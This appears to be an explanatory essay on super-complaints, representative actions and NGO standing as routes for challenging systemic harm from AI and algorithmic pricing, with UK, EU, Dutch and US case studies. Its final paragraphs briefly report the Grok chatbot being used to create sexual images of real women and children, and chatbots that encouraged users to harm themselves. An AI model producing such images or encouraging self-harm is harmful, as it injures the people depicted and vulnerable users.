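# Collective complaints as a check on systemic harm from AI: super-complaints, representative actions and NGO standing

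## Harms no single person can prove, and who may complain about them

A collective complaint is a complaint or lawsuit that one party, usually an organisation, brings on behalf of many people with the same grievance. Consumer groups have long used such complaints against unfair contract terms and overpriced services. They have started to matter for artificial intelligence because software now applies the same rule to very large numbers of people when it makes, or helps to make, decisions such as which job applications a recruiter reads, which welfare claimants an inspector visits and who sees an advertisement. A fault in such a rule causes a *systemic harm*, meaning harm that comes from how a system works across many people rather than from an error in one case. Responsibility may lie with the *provider*, the firm that makes the system, or with the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it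 on people. The people affected have often heard only of the deployer.

Three legal routes allow somebody else to complain on behalf of the person harmed. A *super-complaint* asks a regulator to look into a feature of a market or service, and the regulator has to reply. A *representative action* is a court case that one party brings for a group of people who are not parties to it. *NGO standing* is the right of a non-profit organisation to bring a case or a complaint without being the victim. The routes overlap, and a consumer association that sues a company may be using two at once. They differ in how much the complainant has to show before a regulator or court will consider the complaint, and meeting that requirement is a large part of the difficulty with AI systems.

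### What one applicant can see

Suppose a company uses a screening tool to sift applications, for jobs or perhaps for loans, and the tool accepts 12% of applicants from group A and 8% of applicants from group B. A woman from group B applies and gets a rejection. She has seen one outcome. She has no comparison group and no access to the model, so all she can do is ask how well a rejection fits each of two stories. If the tool passes her group at 8%, the chance of a rejection is 0.92. If it passes her group at 12%, the same as group A, the chance is 0.88. Dividing one by the other:

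0.92 / 0.88 ≈ 1.05

Her rejection is only about 1.05 times as likely if the tool disfavours her group as if it doesn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that it does should raise that to about 51%. Each further rejection multiplies the odds by the same small factor, so she would need 68 independent rejections in a row to shift the odds twentyfold.

Now put the applicants side by side. With 100 from each group, the expected result is 12 acceptances against 8. The standard error of the gap, which measures how far luck alone usually moves it, is

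√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 100) ≈ 0.042

and so a gap of 0.04 is about 0.9 standard errors wide. If the tool treated the groups alike, luck would still produce a gap that wide, in one direction or the other, about one time in three. With 1,000 applicants from each group the percentages stay the same but the standard error shrinks to 0.013. The gap now comes to about 3.0 standard errors, and luck would produce it about three times in a thousand. The usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors, falls at roughly 430 applicants per group. The tool is exactly as unfair at every one of these sizes; only the number of cases in view has changed.

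This calculation is harder to do in practice. It requires a record of which group each applicant belongs to, and many deployers do not keep one. An organisation that invites complaints will hear from people the tool rejected, because those it accepted have no reason to write in, and nobody can calculate an acceptance rate from rejections alone. A gap of three standard errors more or less rules out chance, but it does not prove discrimination, because the applicants in group A may have had more experience or better credit records. To settle that, an investigator needs the applications or the model, and the company holds both.

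Even when the gap between the groups is fully proved, an individual applicant may still be unable to prove that it harmed her. Suppose 80 of 1,000 applicants from group B get through, when 120 would have at group A's rate. Forty of the 920 rejected applicants have lost a place, but the figures don't show which ones. On the simplest assumption, that an even-handed tool would have passed the same 80 people and 40 more, any given rejected applicant has a 40/920 chance, a little over 4%, of being one of the forty. A civil court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities could therefore reject all 920 claims, one by one, while accepting that the tool had wronged forty of the applicants. Discrimination law in many countries eases this problem by shifting the burden of proof to the defendant, but only once the claimant has produced facts that suggest discrimination, and a rejected applicant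 has only her rejection letter.

Legal scholars reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic. Capellà i Ricart (2025), in *Fundamental Rights’ Protection in the Digital Environment*, argues that digital infringements spread small harms over millions of people, that opaque algorithms make evidence harder to obtain, and that in the worst case victims do not know anyone has infringed their rights. She also cites research suggesting that people feel less moral outrage at harm from an algorithm than at harm from a human being, which makes such harm more likely to go without protest. Her remedy is collective action, but she wants public bodies to lead it more than charities, partly because public bodies can obtain information. This preference has some merit, since a charity that takes up a person's complaint does not gain access to the company's records. Depending on the route, though, the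 charity may get the attention of somebody who can demand them.

### Super-complaints to a regulator

The British super-complaint comes from section 11 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*. Only a "designated consumer body" may make one, meaning an organisation that the Secretary of State has named by order as representing consumers' interests. The body must claim that a feature of a UK market, or a combination of features, "is or appears to be significantly harming the interests of consumers". The complaint goes to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the general competition and consumer regulator, or in some industries to the specialist regulator.

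Under the guidance in *Super-complaints* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025), an applicant for the list is expected to show independence, considerable experience of representing consumers (normally at least two years) and the ability to put together reasoned complaints on a range of issues, with economists on staff or hired from outside. A body that also runs a business must promise to make no super-complaints about the markets in which that business trades, and any body that makes frivolous complaints can lose its status. The Department says the procedure is needed because individual consumers seldom have the information to judge that a market has failed, which is close to the point of the worked example.

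The body has to show rather little by the standards of a court. The words "or appears to be" already reduce what it must show, and guidance from the regulator that first ran the scheme, the Office of Fair Trading's *Super-complaints* (2003), reduced it further. The Office wanted "a reasoned case for further investigation", with documents where possible, and did not expect evidence strong enough to justify immediate action. It listed 23 kinds of information that might help, including prices, market shares, the scale of the harm, its effect on vulnerable groups and how well buyers can judge what they are buying. Officials would then test the evidence and make wider enquiries, including of the businesses concerned. They would also obtain any information that the regulator was better placed than the complainant to get.

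Within 90 days after the day it receives the complaint, the CMA must publish a response that states whether it will act, what it proposes to do, and its reasons for acting or not. The government's guide *What are super-complaints?* (2015) lists the possible outcomes, which include enforcement, voluntary changes by the industry, a market study, a recommendation to government, and a finding that the complaint had no foundation. None of these compensates consumers. Most of them begin a further process, so the harm may continue long after the CMA has decided what to do.

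The power also has limits that matter for AI. It covers only consumers, meaning people to whom a business supplies or seeks to supply goods or services. That includes a loan applicant, but not a job applicant, who is buying nothing from the employer, or a welfare claimant, who is not a customer of the state in the relevant sense. The Office of Fair Trading added that other competition or consumer law might work faster when the problem is a single firm's conduct. Parliament has since created a separate super-complaint for online services, with its own criteria, under the Online Safety Act 2023.

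### Representative actions in court

Unlike a regulator, which can decline to act, a court has to decide the case before it, though it may first decide that the claimant had no right to bring it. The European Union's common framework is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), known as the Representative Actions Directive. Since 25 June 2023, every member state has had to offer at least one procedure by which a *qualified entity*, a non-profit or public body authorised by the state, can sue traders on behalf of consumers. For cross-border cases, the organisation must show twelve months of public activity in consumer protection, a non-profit character and independence from anyone with an economic interest in the lawsuit, and it must publish its sources of funding. For domestic cases, each country sets its own criteria and may authorise a body for one case only.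 The action must be based on a breach of one of the EU laws listed in the Directive's annex, which include data protection law and, through an amendment in the EU's AI Act, the AI Act itself.

The obstacles that remain depend on what the organisation asks for. An *injunction* is a court order to stop or change a practice, and the European Parliament and Council removed most of the obstacles that defeat a single applicant seeking one. No consumer has to sign up. The organisation need not prove that anyone suffered actual loss, or that the trader meant harm or was careless. National law may oblige it to consult the trader first, but if the practice has not stopped within two weeks of asking for a consultation, the organisation can sue. The court can order the practice to stop without anyone working out which forty of the 920 lost a place.

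When a claim seeks compensation, the money has to go to somebody, so the Directive requires consumers to express, "explicitly or tacitly", whether they want the organisation to represent them. Each country can choose an *opt-in* system, in which a claim covers only the people who sign up, or an *opt-out* system, in which it covers everyone in the group who does not leave. People who live outside the country where the claim is brought must always opt in. Opt-in is a poor fit for a harm that its victims have not noticed, because someone who does not know that a tool marked her down will not sign up to a claim about it. The losing side pays the winner's costs, under conditions set by national law, so the organisation bears the financial risk. Individual consumers ordinarily pay nothing towards these costs, though a country may let the organisation charge them a modest entry fee.

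While a claim for an injunction is pending, the time limit for compensation claims stops running, and a final ruling that a practice broke the law can serve as evidence in a later compensation claim. A cautious organisation may therefore seek an injunction first and decide later who should be compensated.

Article 18 of the Directive requires that courts have the power to order a defendant or third party to disclose evidence. The qualified entity must first provide the "reasonably available evidence" that supports its action and indicate that the defendant or third party holds more. The order remains subject to national rules on confidentiality and proportionality, and a company will usually argue that its model is a trade secret. The organisation also needs some evidence before it can obtain more, and national courts will have to decide how much is "reasonably available" when the tool is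 secret.

In a US *class action*, one or more of the people harmed sue on behalf of the whole group under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A judge must first certify the class by finding that its members are too numerous to sue jointly, that they share questions of law or fact, that the lead claimants' claims are typical, and that the lead claimants will represent the others fairly. If the class seeks damages, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and members must get notice and a chance to opt out. If it seeks an injunction, the defendant must have acted on grounds that apply to the whole group, and the rule gives members no right to opt out. When software applies one rule to everybody, claimants may find certification easier because they can point to a common practice, which they could not do with thousands of separate decisions by human managers.

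A *collective action* is a different procedure, which Congress created for wage claims in the Fair Labor Standards Act and extended to age discrimination at work. Workers in a similar situation opt in by written consent and become parties, so the procedure is only loosely "representative".

American claimants have two advantages over most European ones. They can obtain more evidence from the other side through discovery, the American term for disclosure, and they do not normally pay the other side's lawyers if they lose. But discovery mostly starts after the judge has ruled that the complaint states a plausible claim. The lead claimant must therefore describe a believable wrong before seeing any of the company's records, which is hard for a woman who knows only that she was rejected.

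### Organisations that complain in their own name

A qualified entity that seeks an injunction already has a form of NGO standing. Data protection law offers another, which does not require the people harmed to be consumers. The rejected job applicant is covered because the tool processed data about her. Article 80 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, provides for this standing in two paragraphs that work quite differently.

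Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, an individual may authorise a non-profit body that is active in data protection and has public-interest aims to act for her. With this authorisation, called a *mandate*, the body can complain to the data protection authority, take the authority or the company to court and, where national law allows, claim compensation for her. This route requires a person who knows or suspects that something has happened to her data. Article 80(2) allows EU countries to let such a body complain or sue without a mandate if it considers that the processing of personal data has infringed somebody's rights. In a country that has not used this option, organisations must find an affected person willing to give a mandate. Even where a country has used it, a recital in the GDPR's preamble excludes claims for compensation without a mandate.

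An authority must deal with a complaint it receives. If it doesn't report progress or an outcome to the complainant within three months, the GDPR lets the complainant take the authority to court over that failure. The GDPR itself sets no deadline for the authority's decision.

The leading case on how much an organisation must show when it acts without a mandate is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited v Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände* (2022), case C-319/20. The federation of German consumer organisations, which had no mandate and named no injured user, sued over notices in Facebook's App Center. The App Center offered free games from other companies, and the notices told users that by playing they allowed the games company to obtain personal data and to publish things, such as their scores, on their behalf. One game claimed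 permission to post users' status and photos. The federation argued that these notices did not meet the legal requirements for consent, and won twice in Berlin. Germany's Federal Court of Justice thought the federation was right on the substance but was unsure whether the GDPR, which had come into force in the meantime, had taken away the federation's right to sue. It referred that question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in May 2020.

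The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in April 2022 that the federation could proceed. An organisation need not prove actual harm or identify in advance any individual affected by the processing; identifying a category or group of people may be enough. The judges reasoned that such an action can prevent many infringements and so might be more effective than a lawsuit by one affected person. The Court's press notice, *Consumer protection associations may bring representative actions against infringements of personal data* (2022), says the processing must still be "liable to affect" the rights of identified or identifiable people. Germany had passed no law specifically to implement Article 80(2), but its older consumer legislation was enough. Capellà i Ricart notes that the Court later confirmed this approach in a second Meta case, C-757/22.

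The ruling allows national laws of the German kind but does not oblige any country to have one. It also excuses the organisation from proving harm, but the organisation must still prove an infringement. In the Facebook case, the infringement was in notices that anybody could open and read. Outsiders cannot see a gap between 12% and 8% in the same way. An organisation with standing but no data could sue over the screening tool and lose, unless it found a breach it could document from outside, such as a missing explanation of how the company uses applicants' data.

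Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code goes further than Article 80 requires. Only foundations and associations with full legal capacity can sue under it, as Arons (2020) notes in *Misbruik van bevoegdheid in collectieve acties*, but it is otherwise very broad. According to Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues (2025) in *Vijf jaar WAMCA*, an official evaluation of the law's first five years in its present form, an organisation can sue a company, an individual or the state to protect the similar interests of other people, whether financial or a matter of principle. Until 2020, it could ask only for an order, a prohibition or a declaration that the defendant had acted unlawfully. A reform known as WAMCA then added money damages, on an opt-out basis for people in the Netherlands. In exchange, it set stricter entry requirements for internal supervision, a say for the victims, enough funds, and real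 control over the lawsuit when an outside investor pays for it.

Paragraph 6 of the article keeps a lighter test for claims with an idealistic purpose and very little money at stake, or whose nature otherwise calls for it. An organisation using this route cannot seek monetary damages, but the route suits a rights group objecting to a risk-scoring system. Rijnhout and colleagues counted 95 actions, both ordinary and paragraph 6, between January 2020 and April 2025. Among full proceedings on the merits, 55% of the paragraph 6 cases had finished, against 21% of the ordinary ones. No court had yet given a final ruling on collective damages. Preliminary arguments over whether the organisation could sue at all had taken up much of the time.

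A Dutch organisation must be representative of the people it sues for, and some judges have assessed this partly by numbers. Practitioners on both sides told the evaluation's researchers that this works badly for idealistic claims, which may concern minorities or people without a voice. It would also work badly for algorithmic harm, because few people join an association for those marked down by a secret score.

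### Five questions to put to a case

We have to judge case by case whether any of these routes helped in practice, and a victory in court can be misleading. A group may win with evidence that a journalist found, or lose and still see the company withdraw the tool. Five questions separate whether the route helped from whether the group won.

1. Who surfaced the harm? To surface a harm is to be the first to bring it to light, as distinct from proving or publicising one that others had found. If every complaint follows a newspaper investigation, then the routes make use of discoveries and do not produce them.
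2. Where did the proof come from? It may have come through disclosure, from a regulator's own enquiries, from a leak, from experiments by outsiders, or from a page that anyone could read.
3. What could an individual have shown alone? For the screening tool the answer is almost nothing, but other harms differ. A person who finds a fabricated picture of herself needs no comparison group.
4. What did the case cost, in money and in time? Figures for money are scarce, and Rijnhout and colleagues list the costs of Dutch collective actions among the subjects that still need research. Time matters in its own right, because a company may have replaced the model more than once before anybody rules on the first version.
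5. What changed? A published reply, a finding of unlawfulness, an order, a payment and an actual alteration to the system are different results, and a case can produce one of them without the others.

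## Super-complaints in British consumer markets

Parliament created the super-complaint in 2002, and anyone who wants a total has to add it up from scattered documents. Which?, a consumer association that tests products and campaigns for consumers, counted nine of its own in its *DSIT consultation on super-complaints for the Online Safety Act* and made another in 2025. Citizens Advice, a charity whose local offices help people with debts, benefits and bills, has made at least three. The National Consumer Council, its successor Consumer Focus and the Campaign for Real Ale have each made at least one. That comes to sixteen, and the true figure is probably a little higher, but it is still less than one a year.

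Consumer-wise Consulting has studied the British scheme and advised the Australian government on setting up a similar one. Its *Designated complaints exposure draft* (2024) notes that British groups made fewer complaints than expected and that about half concerned financial services. Few of those went to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and insurers. In March 2022 the FCA (2022) said in response to a freedom-of-information request that it had never received one directly, more than eight years after the government named the first four bodies entitled to send it one.

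Any outsider with some money and patience could often collect the evidence for a super-complaint. When Which? complained to the rail regulator in December 2015 about refunds for late trains, it relied on mystery shoppers and a survey of almost 7,000 passengers. Only one shopper in five heard a full explanation of the refund conditions, according to RAIL's *Which? launches super-complaint on delay refunds* (2015), and only 34% of the passengers entitled to claim had done so.

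Super-complaints have had varied results. In 2010 Consumer Focus complained that banks took too long to transfer cash ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account. By the end of that year providers had accepted a limit of 15 working days, and they met it for 93% of transfers in 2011, according to the government's *Financial services super-complainants confirmed by government* (2013). After Which? complained about card surcharges in 2011, twelve airlines dropped them and the government banned excessive ones from April 2013. Also in 2011, Citizens Advice complained about brokers who cold-called people and charged them for loans that did not exist. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT) agreed that the problem was serious. Citizens Advice welcomed the reply but kept asking for a ban on the calls.

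The Campaign for Real Ale, a beer drinkers' group, achieved much less with its complaint about pubs. In October 2009 the OFT declined to refer the complaint to the Competition Commission, which at that time carried out in-depth market investigations. The campaign challenged the refusal before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, whose *Summary of application under section 179 of the Enterprise Act 2002* (2009) records the challenge. The OFT agreed to reconsider and reached the same conclusion a year later.

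### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was supposed to cover repayments for borrowers who fell ill or lost their jobs. Banks and card companies sold it alongside loans, and The Independent reported that by 2006 they were selling about 7 million policies a year. Citizens Advice had been warning about PPI for a decade before it made a super-complaint. The timeline in its *Banks ‘paying the price’ for PPI scandal* starts with a 1995 report on mis-selling and poor service. In 2003 the charity found that fewer than a quarter of its debt clients with PPI could claim on it, and that insurers turned down many who tried.

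The charity submitted the super-complaint to the OFT in September 2005 with a report by two of its staff, Tutton and Hopwood Road (2005), *Protection racket*. It drew on cases from 270 local offices, according to The Independent's *It's high-cost cover, but will it keep the rain out?*, and alleged that premiums could add as much as 25% to the cost of a loan. The charity also argued that policies excluded common reasons for missing repayments, that salespeople used high-pressure tactics, and that insurers handled claims slowly and unfairly.

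Like most complaints, this evidence was a poor guide to how often PPI failed, because people whose policies had paid out were less likely to see a debt adviser. But the cases could show the ways in which the insurance failed, and that the same failures recurred across towns and lenders. That pattern is hard to explain by a few bad salespeople, and under the Act it was enough to oblige the OFT to respond.

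A borrower could see her own premium, but not the share of all premiums that the insurer paid out in claims, which determines whether a policy is good value. She would not normally find out that an exclusion applied to her until she fell ill or lost her job. Most borrowers never claimed, so they had no reason to suspect anything. Someone whose claim failed got a letter citing a clause in her contract, and could easily conclude that she should have read it more carefully. An adviser who had seen many such letters was better placed to identify the product as the problem.

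The OFT announced a market study shortly before its 90 days to respond ran out. This gave it more time to investigate, according to CMS Law-Now's *OFT announces market study into payment protection insurance* (2005). In October 2006 the OFT said it intended to refer the market to the Competition Commission. The Commission eventually banned lenders from selling PPI at the same time as the credit, and after a legal challenge by Barclays the ban took effect in April 2012, six and a half years after the complaint. The banks had a lot of money at stake. Credit Suisse analysts cited in The Independent's *OFT starts payment protection inquiry* estimated that PPI produced more than 10% of gross profits at Barclays, Lloyds TSB and two other lenders.

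The refunds came instead through the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, which was already reviewing PPI sales when Citizens Advice complained and later fined numerous firms. In 2010 it set rules for how firms must handle PPI complaints and compensate customers. The banks went to the High Court to overturn those rules and lost in April 2011. By November 2012, according to Citizens Advice's *The claims pests* (2012), they had set aside £8–10 billion, of which only about half had reached customers, and the money had attracted many claims-management companies that took a share for filing the paperwork. The FCA later set a deadline of August 2019 for new claims. By the end of that year firms had paid out about £38 billion.

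It is debatable how much of this the super-complaint achieved. Citizens Advice's chief executive has correctly said that billions in compensation followed it, but the regulator that secured the refunds had started work before the complaint, which went to a different regulator. The complaint is much more clearly linked to the point-of-sale ban, because it led directly to the OFT's study and the Commission's investigation. The charity also has a strong claim to have brought the harm to light, having published a report on it in 1995.

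### The loyalty penalty

By 2018 the CMA had replaced both the OFT and the Competition Commission. On 28 September that year, Citizens Advice complained to it that companies charged long-standing customers more than new ones for the same service. The complaint covered mobile phones, broadband, cash savings, home insurance and mortgages. Citizens Advice estimated that this cost consumers £4.1 billion a year.

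A figure like that combines two numbers for each market: how many customers pay the long-standing customer's price, and how much more that is than a new customer would pay for something similar. Hypothetically, if two million households each paid £100 a year too much for broadband, the penalty in that market would be £200 million a year. The second number is harder to estimate because it depends on deciding which new deal counts as similar. The total also overstates what customers would save if the practice stopped, because companies use the higher prices partly to fund introductory offers. If they had to charge everybody the same, the price would probably be somewhere between what new and long-standing customers pay now.

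The CMA responded on 19 December, 82 days after receiving the complaint. It found a total penalty of around £4 billion a year, close to the charity's figure, and thought that elderly people and those on low incomes might be more at risk. It recommended reforms in all five markets and opened investigations into anti-virus software, which the charity had not mentioned. The CMA's case page, *‘Loyalty penalty’ super-complaint* (2018), lists what followed: a working group with the regulators for finance, telecoms and energy, a government response, and four progress reports in the two years to December 2020.

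The clearest result came in insurance. Since January 2022 the FCA has barred home and motor insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than they would quote an equivalent new one. Between the complaint and the ban, the FCA carried out its own study of insurance pricing, so here too the super-complaint was one cause among several. The FCA estimated that the new rules would save consumers £4.2 billion over ten years. That is about £420 million a year, roughly a tenth of the charity's annual figure of £4.1 billion, and it includes motor insurance, which the complaint did not cover. No such ban followed for mobile phones, broadband, savings or mortgages.

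A customer could detect the loyalty penalty more easily than the faults of PPI, by comparing her renewal price with a quote for new customers. But she couldn't see the reason for the gap. The CMA's *Tackling the loyalty penalty* (2018) says that suppliers charge more to existing customers "who they think are unlikely to switch". Her price therefore depended partly on a prediction about her own behaviour, which the renewal notice did not mention. An extra £60 on a home insurance bill looks like the result of inflation or local burglaries. Only somebody with prices for many customers could show that the increase was linked to how long a customer had stayed rather than to risk.

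### Which? on home and travel insurance

In the most recent super-complaint, sent to the FCA on 23 September 2025, Which? complained of poor insurance claims handling, confusing sales and the FCA's own failure to protect consumers. Which? had campaigned on insurance since the summer of 2024, and in July 2025 the FCA published a report on how firms handled home and travel claims. HFW's *FCA faces call to action in a super-complaint over consumer harm* explains that Which? thought the report too mild because the FCA had named no firms and taken no enforcement action.

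Which? drew on much broader evidence than the case files of 2005. It attached four of its own earlier studies, including one on Financial Ombudsman Service decisions about delay and distress and one on flood and storm definitions in home policies. It also included an expert legal review of policy wording and the FCA's answer to a freedom-of-information request. Some of the strongest evidence came from the FCA's figures. Browne Jacobson's *FCA acts on home and travel insurance super-complaint* reports that in 2024 insurers accepted 99% of motor claims, but only 80% of claims on stand-alone single-trip travel policies and 74% on contents-only home policies. The FCA attributed the low rates partly to customers misunderstanding their cover. That may be right, but it only moves the blame from claims handling to sales, and Which? had complained about both.

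The FCA replied on 18 December, again within the 90 days. It rejected the charge that it had done too little. Insurance Post's *FCA partly rebuffs Which? but widens insurance crackdown* reports that the regulator did acknowledge problems with complicated policies, sales practices and the supervision of outside claims handlers. Which? had asked for a market study and a joint review with the government of consumer protection in insurance. Which? reports that the FCA promised two major pieces of work for the new year, including an expansion of its existing review of claims handling.

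Insurers were unhappy with the Which? super-complaint. Their trade body, the ABI, said in *The industry's response to super-complaint from Which?* that firms were already acting on the FCA's July recommendations and should have time to make them work. *Gigasure founder slams Which? super-complaint* (Visadavia, 2026) reports that Ernesto Suarez, founder of the insurance firm Gigasure, was still arguing in November 2026 that the complaint had put undue strain on the travel insurance sector.

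### Car insurance and ethnicity

In March 2022 Citizens Advice published research on a harm much more like that of the screening tool described earlier, but this time it did not make a super-complaint. Insurers set car premiums with pricing models that outsiders cannot inspect. The charity suspected that these models produced worse results for people of colour, and tested this in two ways.

The charity began with its own records of more than 18,000 people who came for debt advice in 2021 and had filled in a detailed budget that included the cost of car insurance. People of colour reported paying £250 a year more than white people. Hann, Lynn and colleagues say in *Discriminatory Pricing*, the charity's follow-up a year later, that the pattern held in a regression analysis, which allows for other differences between the groups.

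Citizens Advice also commissioned a consultancy, Europe Economics, to carry out 649 mystery shops using six invented customers across eight English postcodes. Most details stayed the same, including the car, the job and the lack of previous claims. Where people from ethnic minorities made up more than half the population, quotes were at least £280 a year higher, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. To keep the estimate cautious, Citizens Advice compared these quotes with the average price in the postcode that had the smallest share of people of colour. However, Insurance Business' *Ethnicity penalty in the insurance market* reports no statistically significant difference between quotes for different invented customers at the same address.

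So the models seemed to respond to where a driver lived, not who she appeared to be. This fits the Association of British Insurers' reply that insurers never use ethnicity to set prices. It is equally consistent with Citizens Advice's argument, in *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance per year*, that the result could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act, which can occur even if a firm holds no data on ethnicity.

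The weak point of the evidence is that the 649 quotes covered only eight postcodes, which differ in many ways besides the ethnicity of their residents. Citizens Advice maintained that crime, deprivation and road accidents did not explain the gap. An insurer could reply that its own claims data for those streets explained it, and nobody outside the company could check that data.

A single driver could have found out almost nothing, because she sees only the quote for her own address. To learn what her postcode adds to the price, she would have to enter false addresses and then work out which differences between the places were legitimate.

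Citizens Advice could legally have made a super-complaint but did not. Drivers are consumers, the FCA regulates motor insurers, and the charity had been entitled to make super-complaints to the FCA since 2013. Its reasons can only be inferred. *Discriminatory pricing* calls the research exploratory, and an organisation that makes a super-complaint only every few years may not want to base one on evidence from eight postcodes. A super-complaint was also risky, because if the FCA had accepted the insurers' explanation and announced that it would take no action, insurers could have quoted that decision for years. The charity could also ask the FCA to investigate without making a super-complaint, and it did so.

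Still, this looks like the kind of case the super-complaint procedure is meant for. Citizens Advice had found a worrying pattern but had no access to the models, while the FCA could demand an explanation from the firms. Citizens Advice made its request in a press release instead, so the FCA did not have to respond within 90 days. A year later Citizens Advice found the same £250 gap and asked the FCA again.

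### Slow results, few complainants and no duty to act

Regulators have generally answered super-complaints on time, so the delays come afterwards. Cash ISA transfers took less than a year to improve, and card surcharges took about two. The ban on higher renewal prices took more than three years, and PPI borrowers waited five and a half for the court ruling that cleared the way for refunds. Remedies came fastest where they cost the industry little. Any serious attempt to change the slower markets would have led to long inquiries and court challenges, even without a super-complaint. To start the process earlier, Consumer-wise Consulting wants Australia to allow complaints about the first signs of harm as well as harm already done.

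The list of approved bodies is short, and most have been general consumer groups or watchdogs for particular services such as water and post. No body on the list specialises in software or discrimination. Defenders of a short list usually argue that it produces careful complaints. British experience gives this some support, but also suggests that fears of too many complaints are exaggerated. Consumer-wise Consulting points out that Britain has never capped the number of complaints and has still received few. The list does grow. In February 2026 the government gave the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a charity, the right to complain about financial services and payment systems, as Regulation Tomorrow's *The Financial Services (Designated Consumer Body and Designated Representative Body) Order 2026* (2026) reports. For the separate regime for online services, Which? urged ministers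 to admit a wide range of organisations because users harmed online had no ombudsman to turn to.

The most serious objection is that the regulator has to reply but need not do anything, as the real ale campaign found. The draft Australian law would have gone further by requiring the regulator, within 90 days, either to reject a complaint or to commit to further action. Consumer-wise Consulting strongly favoured super-complaints but thought this might be too prescriptive. Three months may be too short to identify which law a company has broken, and a regulator with only those two choices might reject a complaint that deserved longer study. The OFT could well have rejected the PPI complaint under such a rule in December 2005, when it was ready to promise only more research.

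## Ofcom's super-complaint regime for online services

Section 169 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets organisations make super-complaints on behalf of users or the wider public to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which enforces the Act. The Act requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. It covers a woman harmed by a fake nude picture on a website she has never used, whereas the consumer super-complaint does not, because the website supplies her with nothing. Ministers set the procedure under section 170 in *The Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025*, and the scheme opened at the turn of 2026.

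A complaint must concern a feature of one or more regulated services, the conduct of the companies that provide them, or both. The organisation must argue that this causes, appears to cause or creates a material risk of significant harm to people, significant damage to their lawful freedom of expression, or some other significant adverse impact. Because a material risk is enough, organisations can complain about harm that has not happened yet, as Consumer-wise Consulting wanted for Australia.

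The Act defines harm as physical or psychological, so a complaint about discrimination may have to rely on the third ground. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), which explains its final guidance, interprets that ground broadly and gives threats to democracy and excessive usage as examples. Meta thought this interpretation was too broad. Ofcom replied that it might accept a complaint about a problem it has no power to fix and refer the problem to another regulator or the government.

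### Who may complain, and with what evidence

Ministers keep no list of approved bodies. Ofcom checks each organisation when it complains, against four criteria:

1. It represents users of regulated services, the public, or a particular group of either.
2. Its governance makes it independent of regulated services. Funding from a technology company, or a company representative on the board, does not rule it out.
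3. It routinely makes a significant contribution, as an expert, to public discussion of online safety.
4. Ofcom can rely on it to have due regard to the guidance.

The third criterion is probably the hardest to meet. Which? pointed out that a charity for older people might notice a harm among its members without ever having published anything on online safety. Ofcom replied that such a charity must meet every criterion. The charity could still join a complaint led by a more specialised group, because Ofcom assesses only the lead organisation.

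Ministers first proposed six eligibility criteria, including considerable experience and a strong record of published research. According to the UK government's *Super-complaints eligible entity criteria and procedural requirements* (2025), charities objected that these would shut out small and new groups, while platforms thought them too loose. The government sided mostly with the charities. It removed the tests of experience and track record, as well as duties to notify Ofcom 30 days before complaining and to consult other bodies or experts first. It kept a limit of one complaint per organisation every six months, but an organisation can replace a pending complaint with a more urgent one.

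The evidence must be relevant, current and objective, and Ofcom must be able to verify the complainant's claims about it. TikTok wanted a standard close to peer-reviewed research, and Meta wanted statistically significant results. The Marie Collins Foundation, a charity that works on child sexual abuse, thought the standard was already "obstructively high". Ofcom replied to all three that the Regulations set the standard and that it could not lower it for small organisations. It does accept interviews and other qualitative research, and does not require conclusive proof of causation. After the consultation, it also agreed to consider evidence more than twelve months old if the complainant explains why it is still current. Ofcom also made a change that companies wanted, and will usually announce a complaint only after it has checked the organisation's eligibility.

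The most important request for opaque AI systems came from two civil society groups, Reset Tech and the OSA Network, which asked Ofcom to commit to using its legal powers to obtain a company's internal data whenever a credible complaint lacked it. Ofcom promised only to use those powers proportionately and to decide promptly whether to use them, so a charity cannot be sure that Ofcom will look inside a model.

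Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether the organisation is eligible, or 15 if it accepted the same organisation within the past five years and nothing relevant has changed. It then has 90 days to publish a response with reasons. It can pause the deadline only while it waits for information from the organisation. The organisation has no right of appeal.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

The Act regulates services on which users encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. In November 2024 Ofcom told companies in an open letter, summarised in DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2024), that generative AI could fall within these categories. The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, complained that Ofcom had repeatedly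 declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the Act's duties on illegal content. MLex reported that Ofcom had admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT occupied a grey area.

Ofcom (2026) clarified in an update on 3 February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if its users cannot interact with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, a reply in a private conversation generally falls outside the duties on illegal content and children's safety unless it draws on a search or users can share it with each other. A chatbot that searches the web for one answer and relies on its training for the next may therefore be regulated only for the first.

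Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows why this distinction matters. Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok's account on the social network X to make sexual images of real women and children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X is a user-to-user service, so the Act applies to images that spread there. But Grok is also available as a separate service, and Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. It could only consider whether xAI was breaking the rule that pornographic services must check users' ages.

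Ofcom has used the same rule against Novi Ltd, which runs an AI companion character service. The law firm Wiggin reports that the investigation concerns age checks and followed incidents elsewhere in which chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. Age checks might keep children away from such a chatbot, but they don't change what it tells adults.

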